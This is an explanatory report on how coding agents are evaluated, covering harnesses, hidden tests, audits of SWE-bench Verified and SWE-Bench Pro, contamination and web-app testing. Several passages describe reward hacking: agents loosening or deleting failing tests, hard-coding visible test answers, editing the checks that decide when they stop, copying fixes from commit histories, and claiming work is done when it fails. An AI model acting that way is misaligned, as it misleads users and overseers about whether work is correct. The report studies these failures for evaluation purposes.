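# Evaluating coding agents: apparent completion and verified correctness

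## What a coding agent does and what "done" can mean

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in repeated steps until it stops on its own. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A person asks the agent to fix a bug or add a feature, for example, and minutes or hours later it returns changed files and a short message describing what it did. That message usually contains a completion claim, a statement that the requested work is finished or works. Much of the evaluation of coding agents consists of finding out how often such claims are true, which depends on what "done" means and who checks.

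The question matters more now that agents finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research group METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours of expert work. Anyone who knows the project can check a ten-line fix by reading it, but with a day's worth of code, the user accepts much of the work without checking it.

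### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent turns that text into actions. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call, such as a shell for running commands. The model answers with either a tool call or a final message. After a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one request. It ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and control returns to the user.

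A coding agent usually reads the request, inspects the repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history), edits files, runs the program or its tests, reads the output, revises, then submits the work and reports on it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups these steps into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

Anthropic also gives an example in which the user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. In the first round, Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it opens the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it makes no tool call and only reports that the bug is fixed and the three tests pass, so the loop ends. That report may be true, but it is based on only three tests. If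 the login code also accepted an empty password and none of the tests tried one, the loop would end the same way.

### The harness, and who ends the loop

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula "agent = model + harness" and examines the source code of eleven harnesses, from mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python with a single tool, to Codex, which has roughly 1.1 million lines of Rust. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs and when execution may stop. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update can change much of this while the model stays the same. A benchmark score therefore measures the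 model and the harness together.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. A requirement can therefore be missing from the model's input by the time the agent judges whether it has met it.

The word "harness" has older uses too. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that "test harness" predates generative AI and that machine-learning researchers have long used "harness" for an evaluation suite. An evaluation harness runs an agent on a set of tasks and grades the results. Barbaste and colleagues say that it wraps an agent, whereas an agent harness wraps a model.

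By default, the model ends the loop by not calling another tool. The user can also interrupt it, and the harness can cap the number of rounds or the money spent. In the login example, a cap of two rounds would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. A run that hits its cap may end without a completion claim, whatever state the code is in. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* states that reaching a budget limit is not the same as completing the objective.

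Some harnesses add a check before the agent stops. In Claude Code, the user can set a goal, and each time the agent finishes a turn, a separate model reads the conversation and decides whether the goal is met, not yet met or impossible. Anthropic cautions that this evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the agent has already shown. It can send the agent back to work if the conversation shows a failing test, but it has little evidence of a problem when the tests pass and are too weak. Codex lets the working model decide, though OpenAI has the harness include an instruction to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as test output, before marking a goal complete. A script is stricter than either, because it can check the code directly instead of relying on the conversation. Claude Code lets users attach one that runs whenever the agent tries to stop,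 but an agent with permission to edit the tests that the script runs can still change the result.

### Five meanings of "done"

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* uses the small request to create a like button as its example. With some invented detail, the same example can help distinguish five things people mean when they call such work done.

In the weakest sense, "done" means that the agent says it has finished. For example, the agent reports that "the like button is in place", and the page does show a heart icon. This is apparent completion, which means that the agent reports the work as finished, or the work looks finished, whether or not it is correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may end by saying that it has booked the flight, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Any error can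 go unnoticed when the agent's claim is the only evidence, because the basic loop does not require a check before the agent makes that claim.

A better-founded claim is that the visible tests pass. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with an expected one. Visible tests are the ones the agent can run while it works, whether they were already in the repository or the agent wrote them. If the agent writes a test that clicks the button and expects the count to go from 0 to 1, a pass shows that the button works in that case. But the agent wrote the code and the test from the same reading of the request, so a misreading is likely to affect both. The agent can also make a failing test pass by loosening the test.

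Hidden tests run after submission, and the agent never sees them. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, built from real bug reports, use hidden tests for grading. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the parts of such a task. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the change. For example, one might check that clicking the button a second time withdraws the like. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and must still pass, such as a test that readers can post comments. They catch regressions, which are changes that break behaviour that worked before. The task also comes with a reference patch, the human-written change that originally solved it. Running the tests on that patch shows that at least one solution can pass.

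Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, keep their hidden tests in a separate container that receives only the code the agent has committed. They call a submission a "silent miss" if it fails the hidden tests but the agent, which is not told the result, treats it as done.

Hidden tests can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a wrong or incomplete solution that the grader accepts, such as a like button that passes every test but corrupts the count when someone deletes a post. A false fail is a valid solution that the grader rejects. Anthropic gives the example of a task that requires a script but doesn't specify a file path, while the tests check for it at a specific path.

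Expert acceptance covers qualities that tests seldom check, such as security, readability, and whether the change does more than anyone asked for. A maintainer might reject a change that passes every test because the agent copied forty lines from an existing module instead of calling it. However, reviewers have limited attention, they tire, and they disagree with one another. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, imagines a reviewer who has passing tests and a compact list of changed lines, but nothing to show whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

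Finally, "done" can mean that the change works in use. Use exposes the software to real data, odd devices, heavy traffic and the passage of time, which can reveal faults that the tests didn't cover and the maintainer didn't anticipate. For example, two readers might press the like button at the same instant and the site might record only one like. But evidence from use is slow to arrive and hard to interpret. Anthropic describes monitoring of live systems as reactive, since problems reach users before the developers hear of them, and as noisy, with no known right answer to grade against. Software with a security hole can also appear to work until someone exploits it.

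Work can meet some of these standards without meeting the ones before them. A like button that fails hidden tests because of a file path may still work well for its users, and software full of duplicated code can run for years.

### Verified against what?

Verified correctness means that a check the agent did not write and cannot alter has shown that the work meets the request. This rules out the agent's own tests, however good they are. The check can be a set of hidden tests or an expert's review, which leaves more room for judgement.

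A claim that code is "verified" is incomplete unless it names the specification and the check. The request for a like button doesn't specify what a second click should do. One engineer would have it withdraw the like, and another would have it do nothing. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and differ over edge cases like this. Until someone decides what the second click should do, neither behaviour is wrong, and a hidden test that expects one of them adds a requirement that wasn't in the request.

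Jarmak distinguishes two ways a check can fall short. The verifier may not have run properly on the code, as when a test suite crashes at the start and the log shows no failures. Or it may have run properly but be unable to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable, because it never tests the cases that matter. Jarmak also ties each verdict to one version of the code, one version of the verifier and one environment. "Verified" therefore means something like "this version passed these tests on this machine", and the tests need to be run again after the code is edited.

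### From single verdicts to scores

Agents vary from run to run, so one attempt at a task is weak evidence. The usual measure is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. An evaluator can estimate it by running the agent several times on each task and averaging the success rates across tasks. An agent that solves a task in six attempts out of eight has an estimated pass@1 of 0.75 on that task. If attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, about 42%. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, but this helps a user only if somebody can tell which attempts succeeded.

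A score can also mislead when every verdict behind it is accurate. This can happen through contamination, when a benchmark's tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data, which is a serious risk if the tasks come from public repositories. A patch the model recalls from training is still correct, but the score is then weaker evidence of how the model will perform on tasks it has never seen.

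Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. An agent might write code that recognises a visible test's inputs and returns the expected answers, or delete the test. Hidden tests in a separate container prevent both, but not every form of reward hacking. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment, partly because an agent can otherwise find traces of earlier attempts in the repository's history.

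### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, reports 97 complete and gives up on three. Seventy of the 97 pass the hidden tests, so a benchmark would score the agent at 70%. A reviewer who reads those 70 would accept 40.

Of the 97 tasks the agent claims to have completed, 27 (28%) fail the hidden tests. Of the 70 that pass, the reviewer rejects 30 (43%). The 28% measures the gap between the agent's reports and the test results, and the 43% measures the gap between the test results and the reviewer's standard. Either rate can fall without the other falling. The first would fall if the agent admitted that it could not finish 20 of the 27 tasks that failed. The second would fall if the agent's work and reports stayed the same but the benchmark's makers added hidden tests that caught 20 of the 30 changes the reviewer rejected.

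| Invented case | Completion claims | Hidden-test passes | Claims that fail hidden tests | Passes the reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 70 | 27 of 97 (28%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Agent admits 20 failures | 77 | 70 | 7 of 77 (9%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Tests catch 20 more faults | 97 | 50 | 47 of 97 (48%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

When an agent reports more candidly, the share of failed claims falls by two thirds, but the reviewer still has just as much work to reject. Stricter tests make the same agent look far less truthful, even though its code and messages have not changed.

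We also can't add the 27 and the 30 to get 57 wrong solutions. The reviewer never saw the 27, and some of them may be false fails. Some of the 30 may behave correctly but duplicate code, which makes them unwelcome but not false passes. The 40 that the reviewer accepted may still contain a bug that nobody has encountered.

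## Benchmarks graded by hidden tests, and what audits of them found

Most audits of hidden tests concern SWE-bench and the benchmarks derived from it, which all take their tests from the history of real software projects. This makes it easy to produce many tasks, but a developer who writes a test for a bug fix wants to know whether that particular fix works, and has no reason to allow for other fixes that someone else might have written.

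### How a bug report becomes a graded task

On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, users report faults by opening issues. A developer proposes changes to fix the fault in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. The 2023 benchmark SWE-bench contains 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, each paired with its fix. Brand and Denain explain that it includes only merged pull requests that also changed the project's tests.

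The pull request's changes to the program become the reference patch, and its changes to the tests become the hidden tests. The hidden tests are run on the repository as it stood just before the merge, then again with the reference patch applied, to sort them into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, the login code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The reference patch adds two lines that make the function return early if either the username or the password is missing. The agent receives only the old repository and the text of the issue. After it submits a patch, the grader runs both groups of tests, and the task counts as solved only if every test passes.

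The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break code elsewhere in the project and still count as a solution. Brand and Denain cite Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' full test suites and found such regressions.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes, issues that allowed several readings, or tests that failed because of the operating system or Python version. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a filtered version. Three software developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 in which the reviewers saw no major problem.

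SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding benchmark for laboratories to cite when they released a model. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of its tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI began to ask whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

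Deng and colleagues had meanwhile released SWE-Bench Pro (2025), which has longer tasks from public and private repositories, including 731 in the public set. Besides describing the problem, each task lists requirements and describes the interface, which can include function names and message wording that the tests rely on. This should reduce guesswork considerably. Frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

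### Tests that accept wrong patches

The first large check on Verified's grading, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), was a search for false passes. The researchers had GPT-4o, now an old language model, read each issue and the surrounding code and write additional tests. They ran these tests with the reference patch applied, then with an agent's patch that had already passed. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

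One example comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The issue asks that a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its inputs, x and y. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The original test removes x and y from the same rows, so the lengths match and the patch passes. But if one of seven rows is missing only its x value, the patch is left with six x values and seven y values, and the function raises an error on data it was supposed to handle.

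Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in Verified with tests this weak. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, of which 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The grader also misread some test logs. It extracts the names of passing tests from the log, but when a test's entry ran over two lines, it could record a line of description as the name. Correcting this changed the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. Across Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original SWE-bench, the two faults had let 345 wrong patches pass.

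The effect on scores was modest. The Amazon agent that led the Verified leaderboard in December 2024 fell from 55% to 53.6%, tying for first with devlo, an agent that had scored 54.2%. Eleven of the 45 entries changed rank. But the method could examine only tasks that at least one agent had solved, and an added test catches only the mistakes its author thought of.

A later, more thorough project, *SWE-ABS* (2026), generates patches that are plausible but deliberately wrong, then writes tests to catch them. In one case, a Django fix has to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tries only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches pass without making the conversion. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) report in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the strengthened tests reject about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions to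 Verified. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, since a new test can be too strict. *SWE-ABS* includes a step to keep its tests from fitting the reference patch too closely, and the accuracy of the 20% figure depends on how well that step works.

*TestJack* (2026) gives a compact way to put the problem. Call the behaviour that a task requires B(P) and the behaviour that its tests check B(T₀). A passing patch is guaranteed to be right only on B(T₀), so whatever faults it has lie in the difference, B(P) \ B(T₀). To prove a false pass, an auditor needs one "witness" test, which checks a genuine requirement, passes on the reference patch and fails on the agent's. (Even a patch without such faults may fail to satisfy a project's maintainers, who turn down many that pass.)

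False fails can't be proved this way. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, a patch that fails may be wrong, or it may be correct but rejected by a faulty test, and the only way to tell is to judge it against an informally worded issue. Audits of strict tests therefore rely on human judgment much more than UTBoost does, so it matters who made the judgments and which tasks they reviewed.

### Which tasks the 59.4% refers to

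*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

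In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced one way of writing the fix. For example, a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behavior the task didn't describe. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one. Agents often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had various other faults.

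Secondary accounts sometimes apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, which would mean 297 faulty tasks. The engineers found 82, or 16% of the 500. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also objects that the rate can't be extended to the remaining tasks, because OpenAI selected hard ones. OpenAI's summary adds to the confusion by describing all of the 59.4% as having tests that reject correct submissions, while the detailed section lists faults in the tests, the problem description or both.

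For the benchmark as a whole, 16% is a lower bound, because this audit did not examine the other 362 tasks. Tests that block correct answers are probably rarer there, since o3 repeatedly passed those tasks. The same reasoning does not apply to tests that are too easy to pass, because an audit that starts from a model's failures is poorly suited to finding them.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain of the research group Epoch AI had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks in Verified were flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, the invalid tasks make up about 6% of the benchmark. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, the share rises to 10%.

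Most of the apparent conflict between "5 to 10%" and "59.4%" comes from different denominators. Among hard tasks, Epoch's figure is 35% and OpenAI's is 59.4%; overall, they are 5 to 10% and at least 16%. Part of the remaining gap may exist because two authors inspecting 40 tasks missed problems that six engineers per task, backed by a second team, would catch. The samples also differed. A task that o3 solved in some of its 64 runs could enter OpenAI's sample but might not have been among Epoch's 85 unsolved tasks. Brand and Denain say they judged strictly to get an upper bound, yet their estimate was still lower than OpenAI's. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

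Aggarwal and Hu avoided the selection problem by rating all 500 tasks in Verified. Two language models from different companies read each task's text and tests, judged whether every correct fix a competent developer might write from that text would pass, and rated the task from 1 to 4. A task counted as overspecified if both models rated it at least 3. Among tasks that earlier evidence had classified, the models flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the fine ones. Across all of Verified, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

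One of these tasks is to stop a date-picking form in Django from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the form to return exactly the text "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify a return value. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Of the 117 flagged tasks, 78 had the milder score of 3, meaning the tests accept only one of several valid choices. The other 39, or 8% of the benchmark, scored 4, meaning the tests depend on the fix's internal implementation. Counting only the tasks that scored 4 gives a figure inside Epoch's range, while counting all 117 gives one above OpenAI's. There is no natural threshold for calling a task flawed, and some of the disagreement between audits is about where to set it.

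### Evidence that models had seen the answers

The second complaint in OpenAI's February audit was contamination. Half of the issues in Verified date from 2020 or earlier, so the training data of any model trained on public code probably includes some of them. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite an estimate that 10.6% of Verified overlaps with the training data of StarCoder, an older open model for code. Overlap shows that a model could have learned an answer, but it doesn't show that the model used one.

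OpenAI's first hint came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which is not clearly specified in the task text. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the parameter's name and a note that it was perhaps added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. The model then implemented it.

To look more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 try to extract answers from three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task text, the reference patch and the tests, and had up to 15 turns per task to try different prompts. A judging model graded how much task-specific detail the models revealed, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5's prompts had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the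 two lines added in the Django login fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had removed. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identifier, returned the text of the problem and the fix, with the line numbers.

These examples differ in strength. GPT-5.2's prompt included the phrase about not querying the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer who read that might write nearly the same early return, though the additional check on the password is harder to explain this way. Reproducing the wording of a comment is stronger evidence, because nobody could deduce it. The `edit_only` case is the only one that shows a model using remembered knowledge while attempting a task, but it remembered Django's release history, which an experienced Django developer might also know. OpenAI did not publish how many of the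 500 tasks each model could reproduce. The evidence establishes contamination in models from three companies, but how many points it adds to any model's score is still unclear.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same probing had found some contamination in Pro, but the cases were fewer and milder than in Verified, and no model had produced a complete reference patch.

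### The second audit and the retraction

That advice lasted until July 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* applied the same scrutiny to the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspect. Two reviews of those 286 then ran in parallel. In one, agents built on Codex investigated each task several times with access to the repository, where they could run tests and check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before consulting the pipeline's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

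OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups. Overly strict tests enforce implementation details, as in the pylint task. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and a reader could not reasonably infer. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the agents judged to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%.

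OpenAI rounded the result to "about 30%" and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for evaluation, arguing that issues and pull requests record people working together, often after long discussion, and were never meant to be self-contained test problems.

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so outside checks are useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the full set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because the text was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. That range excludes tasks that are too easy to pass, which may partly explain why it is below 30%. Aggarwal and Hu used a pair of models that flagged 35% of the public tasks as overspecified, but they had no set of known good Pro tasks to measure false alarms on. These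 figures are imprecise, but all are large enough to matter on a benchmark where competing models may be a few points apart.

### How a model can pass a broken task

OpenAI estimates that 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, which would leave about 512 sound ones. The best pass rate it reports is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even if the model solved every sound task, at least 75 of its passes would be on broken ones.

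The same subtraction works with each review's own count, and the figures for low-coverage tests allow a further step.

| Review | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest passes on broken tasks | Tasks with mainly low-coverage tests | Passes that remain to be explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 | 30 | 26 |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 | 69 | 36 |

These are minimums. If a model solved 90% of the 512 sound tasks, or about 461, its other 126 passes would have to come from broken tasks, and it would have passed more than half of those.

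The table shows that weak tests can't explain all of these passes, though they are the easiest explanation because an incomplete patch can pass them. Even if the model passed every task in the low-coverage group, at least 26 of its passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', were on tasks whose main fault was something else, usually one that should make passing harder.

Some of those may be good guesses, because agents and the original developers often make the same choice when the task leaves it open. If the tests require a list in a certain order and the task text doesn't mention order, an agent that follows the project's habits may still choose the right one. When Aggarwal and Hu tested their judges, the judges flagged four tasks from the "fine" group because the tests demanded an unstated detail, such as an exact error message, yet nearly every top submission had passed them.

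An agent may also pass by recalling the answer, as the `edit_only` case suggests, or by finding it during the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. On a leaderboard, such a pass looks the same as any other, which is one reason people have called for publishing a record of each run. In other cases, the task may have been fair and the reviewers too severe.

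The 80.3% score is therefore hard to correct. Some of the 587 passes are undeserved, and some of the 144 failed patches are probably correct. Subtracting 75 from the 587 passes would remove lucky guesses and legitimate solutions along with the false passes, and it would not correct the false failures.

### Requirements missing from the task text

A hidden test can check the task's stated requirements without adding a new one, unlike a test of the second click on the like button. *Relic* (2026) illustrates the difference. If the task says the program must read any valid JSON file (a common data format), a JSON file the agent has never seen is a proper test. A file in YAML, another format, is not a proper test if the task names only JSON and CSV.

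One way to reduce such gaps is to write specifications specifically for the benchmark. The tasks in *SWE-Milestone* (2026) are stages in the development of real projects. Agents wrote the requirements documents by working backwards from each project's history, and experts then reviewed whether the tasks were solvable. Such a document could still omit something that the tests enforce.

The top 30 submissions to Verified solve 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest, which could mean that the flagged tasks have unfairly strict tests or just that they are harder. Aggarwal and Hu tried to separate these explanations by having a language model loosen the unstated requirements in the tests. They checked that the loosened tests still failed on the unrepaired code and still accepted the reference patch, then regraded old submissions. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass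 tests, 61% now passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so the experiment included a control. When the researchers forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks the patches the researchers inspected missed a case related to the one in the issue. The difference between this 29% and the 61% for flagged tests is good evidence that many flagged tests reject working fixes. It doesn't show that any particular patch is correct, because the model may have removed the part of the test that would have caught a mistake. The researchers therefore treat the gain of 33 to 60 tasks per submission as an upper limit.

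Unfair tests lower models' scores, and they can also change the ranking because they don't affect every model equally. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, 28 of the 30 submissions changed rank, by up to ten places. Scores rose by about 7 to 12 percentage points, so two submissions could switch order only if their original scores were within about five points of each other. A flawed benchmark can therefore still distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but small differences near the top are unreliable.

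Aggarwal and Hu describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revision of SWE-Bench Pro whose makers collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and changed 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is a cleaned successor with 642 tasks. Its makers ran three open-weight models in three harnesses and found that the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether runs succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Three models are a small sample, and a wider range of ability would raise the model's share. Still, when models are this close in ability, the choice of tasks and the fairness of their tests can change a score more than switching models.

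## Testing web interfaces that look finished

The hidden tests in SWE-bench call functions in an existing project. When someone asks for a new web page, the agent decides how to structure the code, so a grader usually doesn't know which functions to call and has to rely on what appears in the browser. A page can look finished there long before it works. A button appears if the markup includes one, even if no code runs when a visitor presses it. The screen also doesn't show whether the visitor's data will remain after a reload or whether the project will start on another computer.

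Suppose a company asks an agent for a page where staff can book meeting rooms. They should be able to choose a room, a date and a time, press "Book", and then see the booking in a list. The agent delivers a tidy page that matches the designer's mock-up. Its code includes a `saveBooking` function that stores a booking, but the agent never connected the button to it, so pressing "Book" does nothing.

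The agent could also have failed less visibly. The button might work, but if the page keeps bookings only in memory, they vanish when the visitor reloads. Or everything might work on the agent's machine, but the delivered project lacks a file the server needs, so the company can't start it. A screenshot from the agent's machine would look the same in all three cases.

### Comparing the page with a picture

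If the designer has supplied a picture of the page, the easiest check is to measure how closely a screenshot of the agent's version matches it. This catches a missing form, wrong colours or a broken layout. It misses a "Book" button that does nothing, or a page that loses its bookings, because a working version would look identical.

Image similarity can be a poor measure even of design. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three people's ratings of how closely generated pages followed their designs with scores from CLIP, a model that can measure how alike two images are. The correlation was near zero (0.04), though the sample of 20 was too small to rule out a moderate one. A weak correlation is plausible because agents often use placeholder pictures, and CLIP scores pages lower for missing photographs that the task never required. A measure that compares the position and type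 of individual page elements did better, with a correlation of 0.66 across 40 applications.

### Asking people which page they prefer

Code Arena, a public leaderboard from LMArena, ranks models by people's votes, without using a reference picture. Each voter sees two applications that different models built for the same request and chooses one.

A vote records which of two results one person preferred after trying whatever they happened to try. That preference can reflect qualities no checklist mentions, such as whether the page is pleasant to use. But a vote has no pass mark, so one page wins even when both are broken. Against a plainer page that works, the booking page may win if the voter only looks at it, but will probably lose if they press "Book". To discover that bookings vanish, the voter would have to make one and then reload the page, which few people would think of doing.

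*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a vote between two applications on Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. One was a polished game that crashed when the player started it, and the other was a plain Sudoku that worked. The voter chose the polished game. The vote doesn't show whether the voter saw the crash and chose the game anyway, or never started it.

Such cases seem to be unusual. Liu and colleagues had an agent try out both applications in 197 pairs and scored them on appearance, usability and how well they met the request. Voters preferred the higher-scoring application in 85.3% of pairs. Among the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, the crashing game was the only disagreement. However, six annotators had reviewed and corrected the votes, so they probably reflect more careful judgment than the public's.

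The agreement is also close for whole models. Seventeen models appear both in this benchmark and on Code Arena's leaderboard of 10 September 2026, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.89. However, results for whole models are a poor guide to any single page. Appearance and usability have a correlation of 0.85 across models but only 0.36 across individual applications. A model that makes attractive pages therefore tends to make usable ones, but a page's attractive appearance is weak evidence that it is usable.

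### Having a model judge the code and screenshots

A language model judge can examine the code as well as the page, and it costs less than a panel of voters. It might detect that the booking page has no form for cancelling, or that the code never stores anything. But it is likely to miss the dead button and count the feature as present, because the screenshot shows "Book" and the code contains `saveBooking`. A careful judge could find that no line connects the two, but that is harder in a project with thousands of lines.

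Liu and colleagues point out that one broken button on the first page can block access to everything behind it. The code for the blocked pages is still there, and a judge that never runs the application may give credit for all of it.

Model judges also differ in how strictly they score. When Liu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge of the same recorded sessions, the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7 out of 100. Both judges ranked 130 of the 136 pairs of models in the same order. These scores can therefore help to rank models, but a score of 75 doesn't mean that an application is three-quarters usable.

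### Scripted tests in a browser

A script can open the page in a real browser, fill in the form, press "Book" and check whether a new line appears in the list. This will catch a button that does nothing. To catch bookings that disappear when the page is reloaded, the script must also reload the page and check the list again.

The script also has to find the button. If it searches for the word "Book" and the agent wrote "Reserve", a working page fails, much as correct patches failed in SWE-bench because a function's name didn't match the tests. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from detailed designs. Their benchmark contains 18 applications, ten for the web and eight for Android phones. Each task includes pictures of every page, a file describing its structure and written requirements. People marked 8,487 interactive components in the designs and recorded where each one belongs,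 the kind of interaction it supports and which page, if any, it leads to.

The evaluator starts the agent's application and looks for an element that corresponds to each component. It gives the element a localization score L, from 0 to 1, for being the right kind of thing in the right place. It then clicks, types into or switches the element and gives the response a behaviour score B, also from 0 to 1. The application's score is the average of L × B over the components that count. A perfectly placed "Book" button that does nothing has L = 1 and B = 0, so it adds nothing to the score. But if the page has 20 controls and the other 19 are perfect, the application still scores 0.95.

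Guo and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and harness, with three runs per task. On the web applications, the average score was 0.642 for localization (placing elements correctly) and 0.543 for behaviour (making them work), and 13 of the 14 systems scored lower on behaviour than on localization. GPT-6 Astra in Codex had the highest localization score, 0.756, but scored only 0.505 on behaviour. Grok 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor had the best combined score, 0.553. On Android, GPT-6 Astra led with 0.378. The gap between localization and behaviour was smaller there, and five systems scored higher on behaviour.

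The scores of 0.642 and 0.543 are on different scales, so they don't prove that agents are better at appearance than at function. Another benchmark, Vision2Web, gives the reverse result. Its tasks require agents to build a working multi-page website from screenshots. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 15 models on 66 of these tasks, and all 13 that delivered any sites scored higher for function than for appearance. GPT-5, for example, scored 64.7 for function and 23.3 for appearance. Agents will look worse at whichever of the two a benchmark measures much more strictly.

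The probes are better evidence. In an audit of web applications from 12 systems, 90.1% had at least one control that did not respond. This figure also needs care, because a web application in the benchmark has about 325 marked components on average, though not all of them count towards the score. If the evaluator wrongly reported 1% of working controls as unresponsive, and its errors were independent, a flawless application with 230 controls would have a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. The average behaviour score of 0.543 is better evidence that the failures are real and common, since occasional false alarms could not lower it that far.

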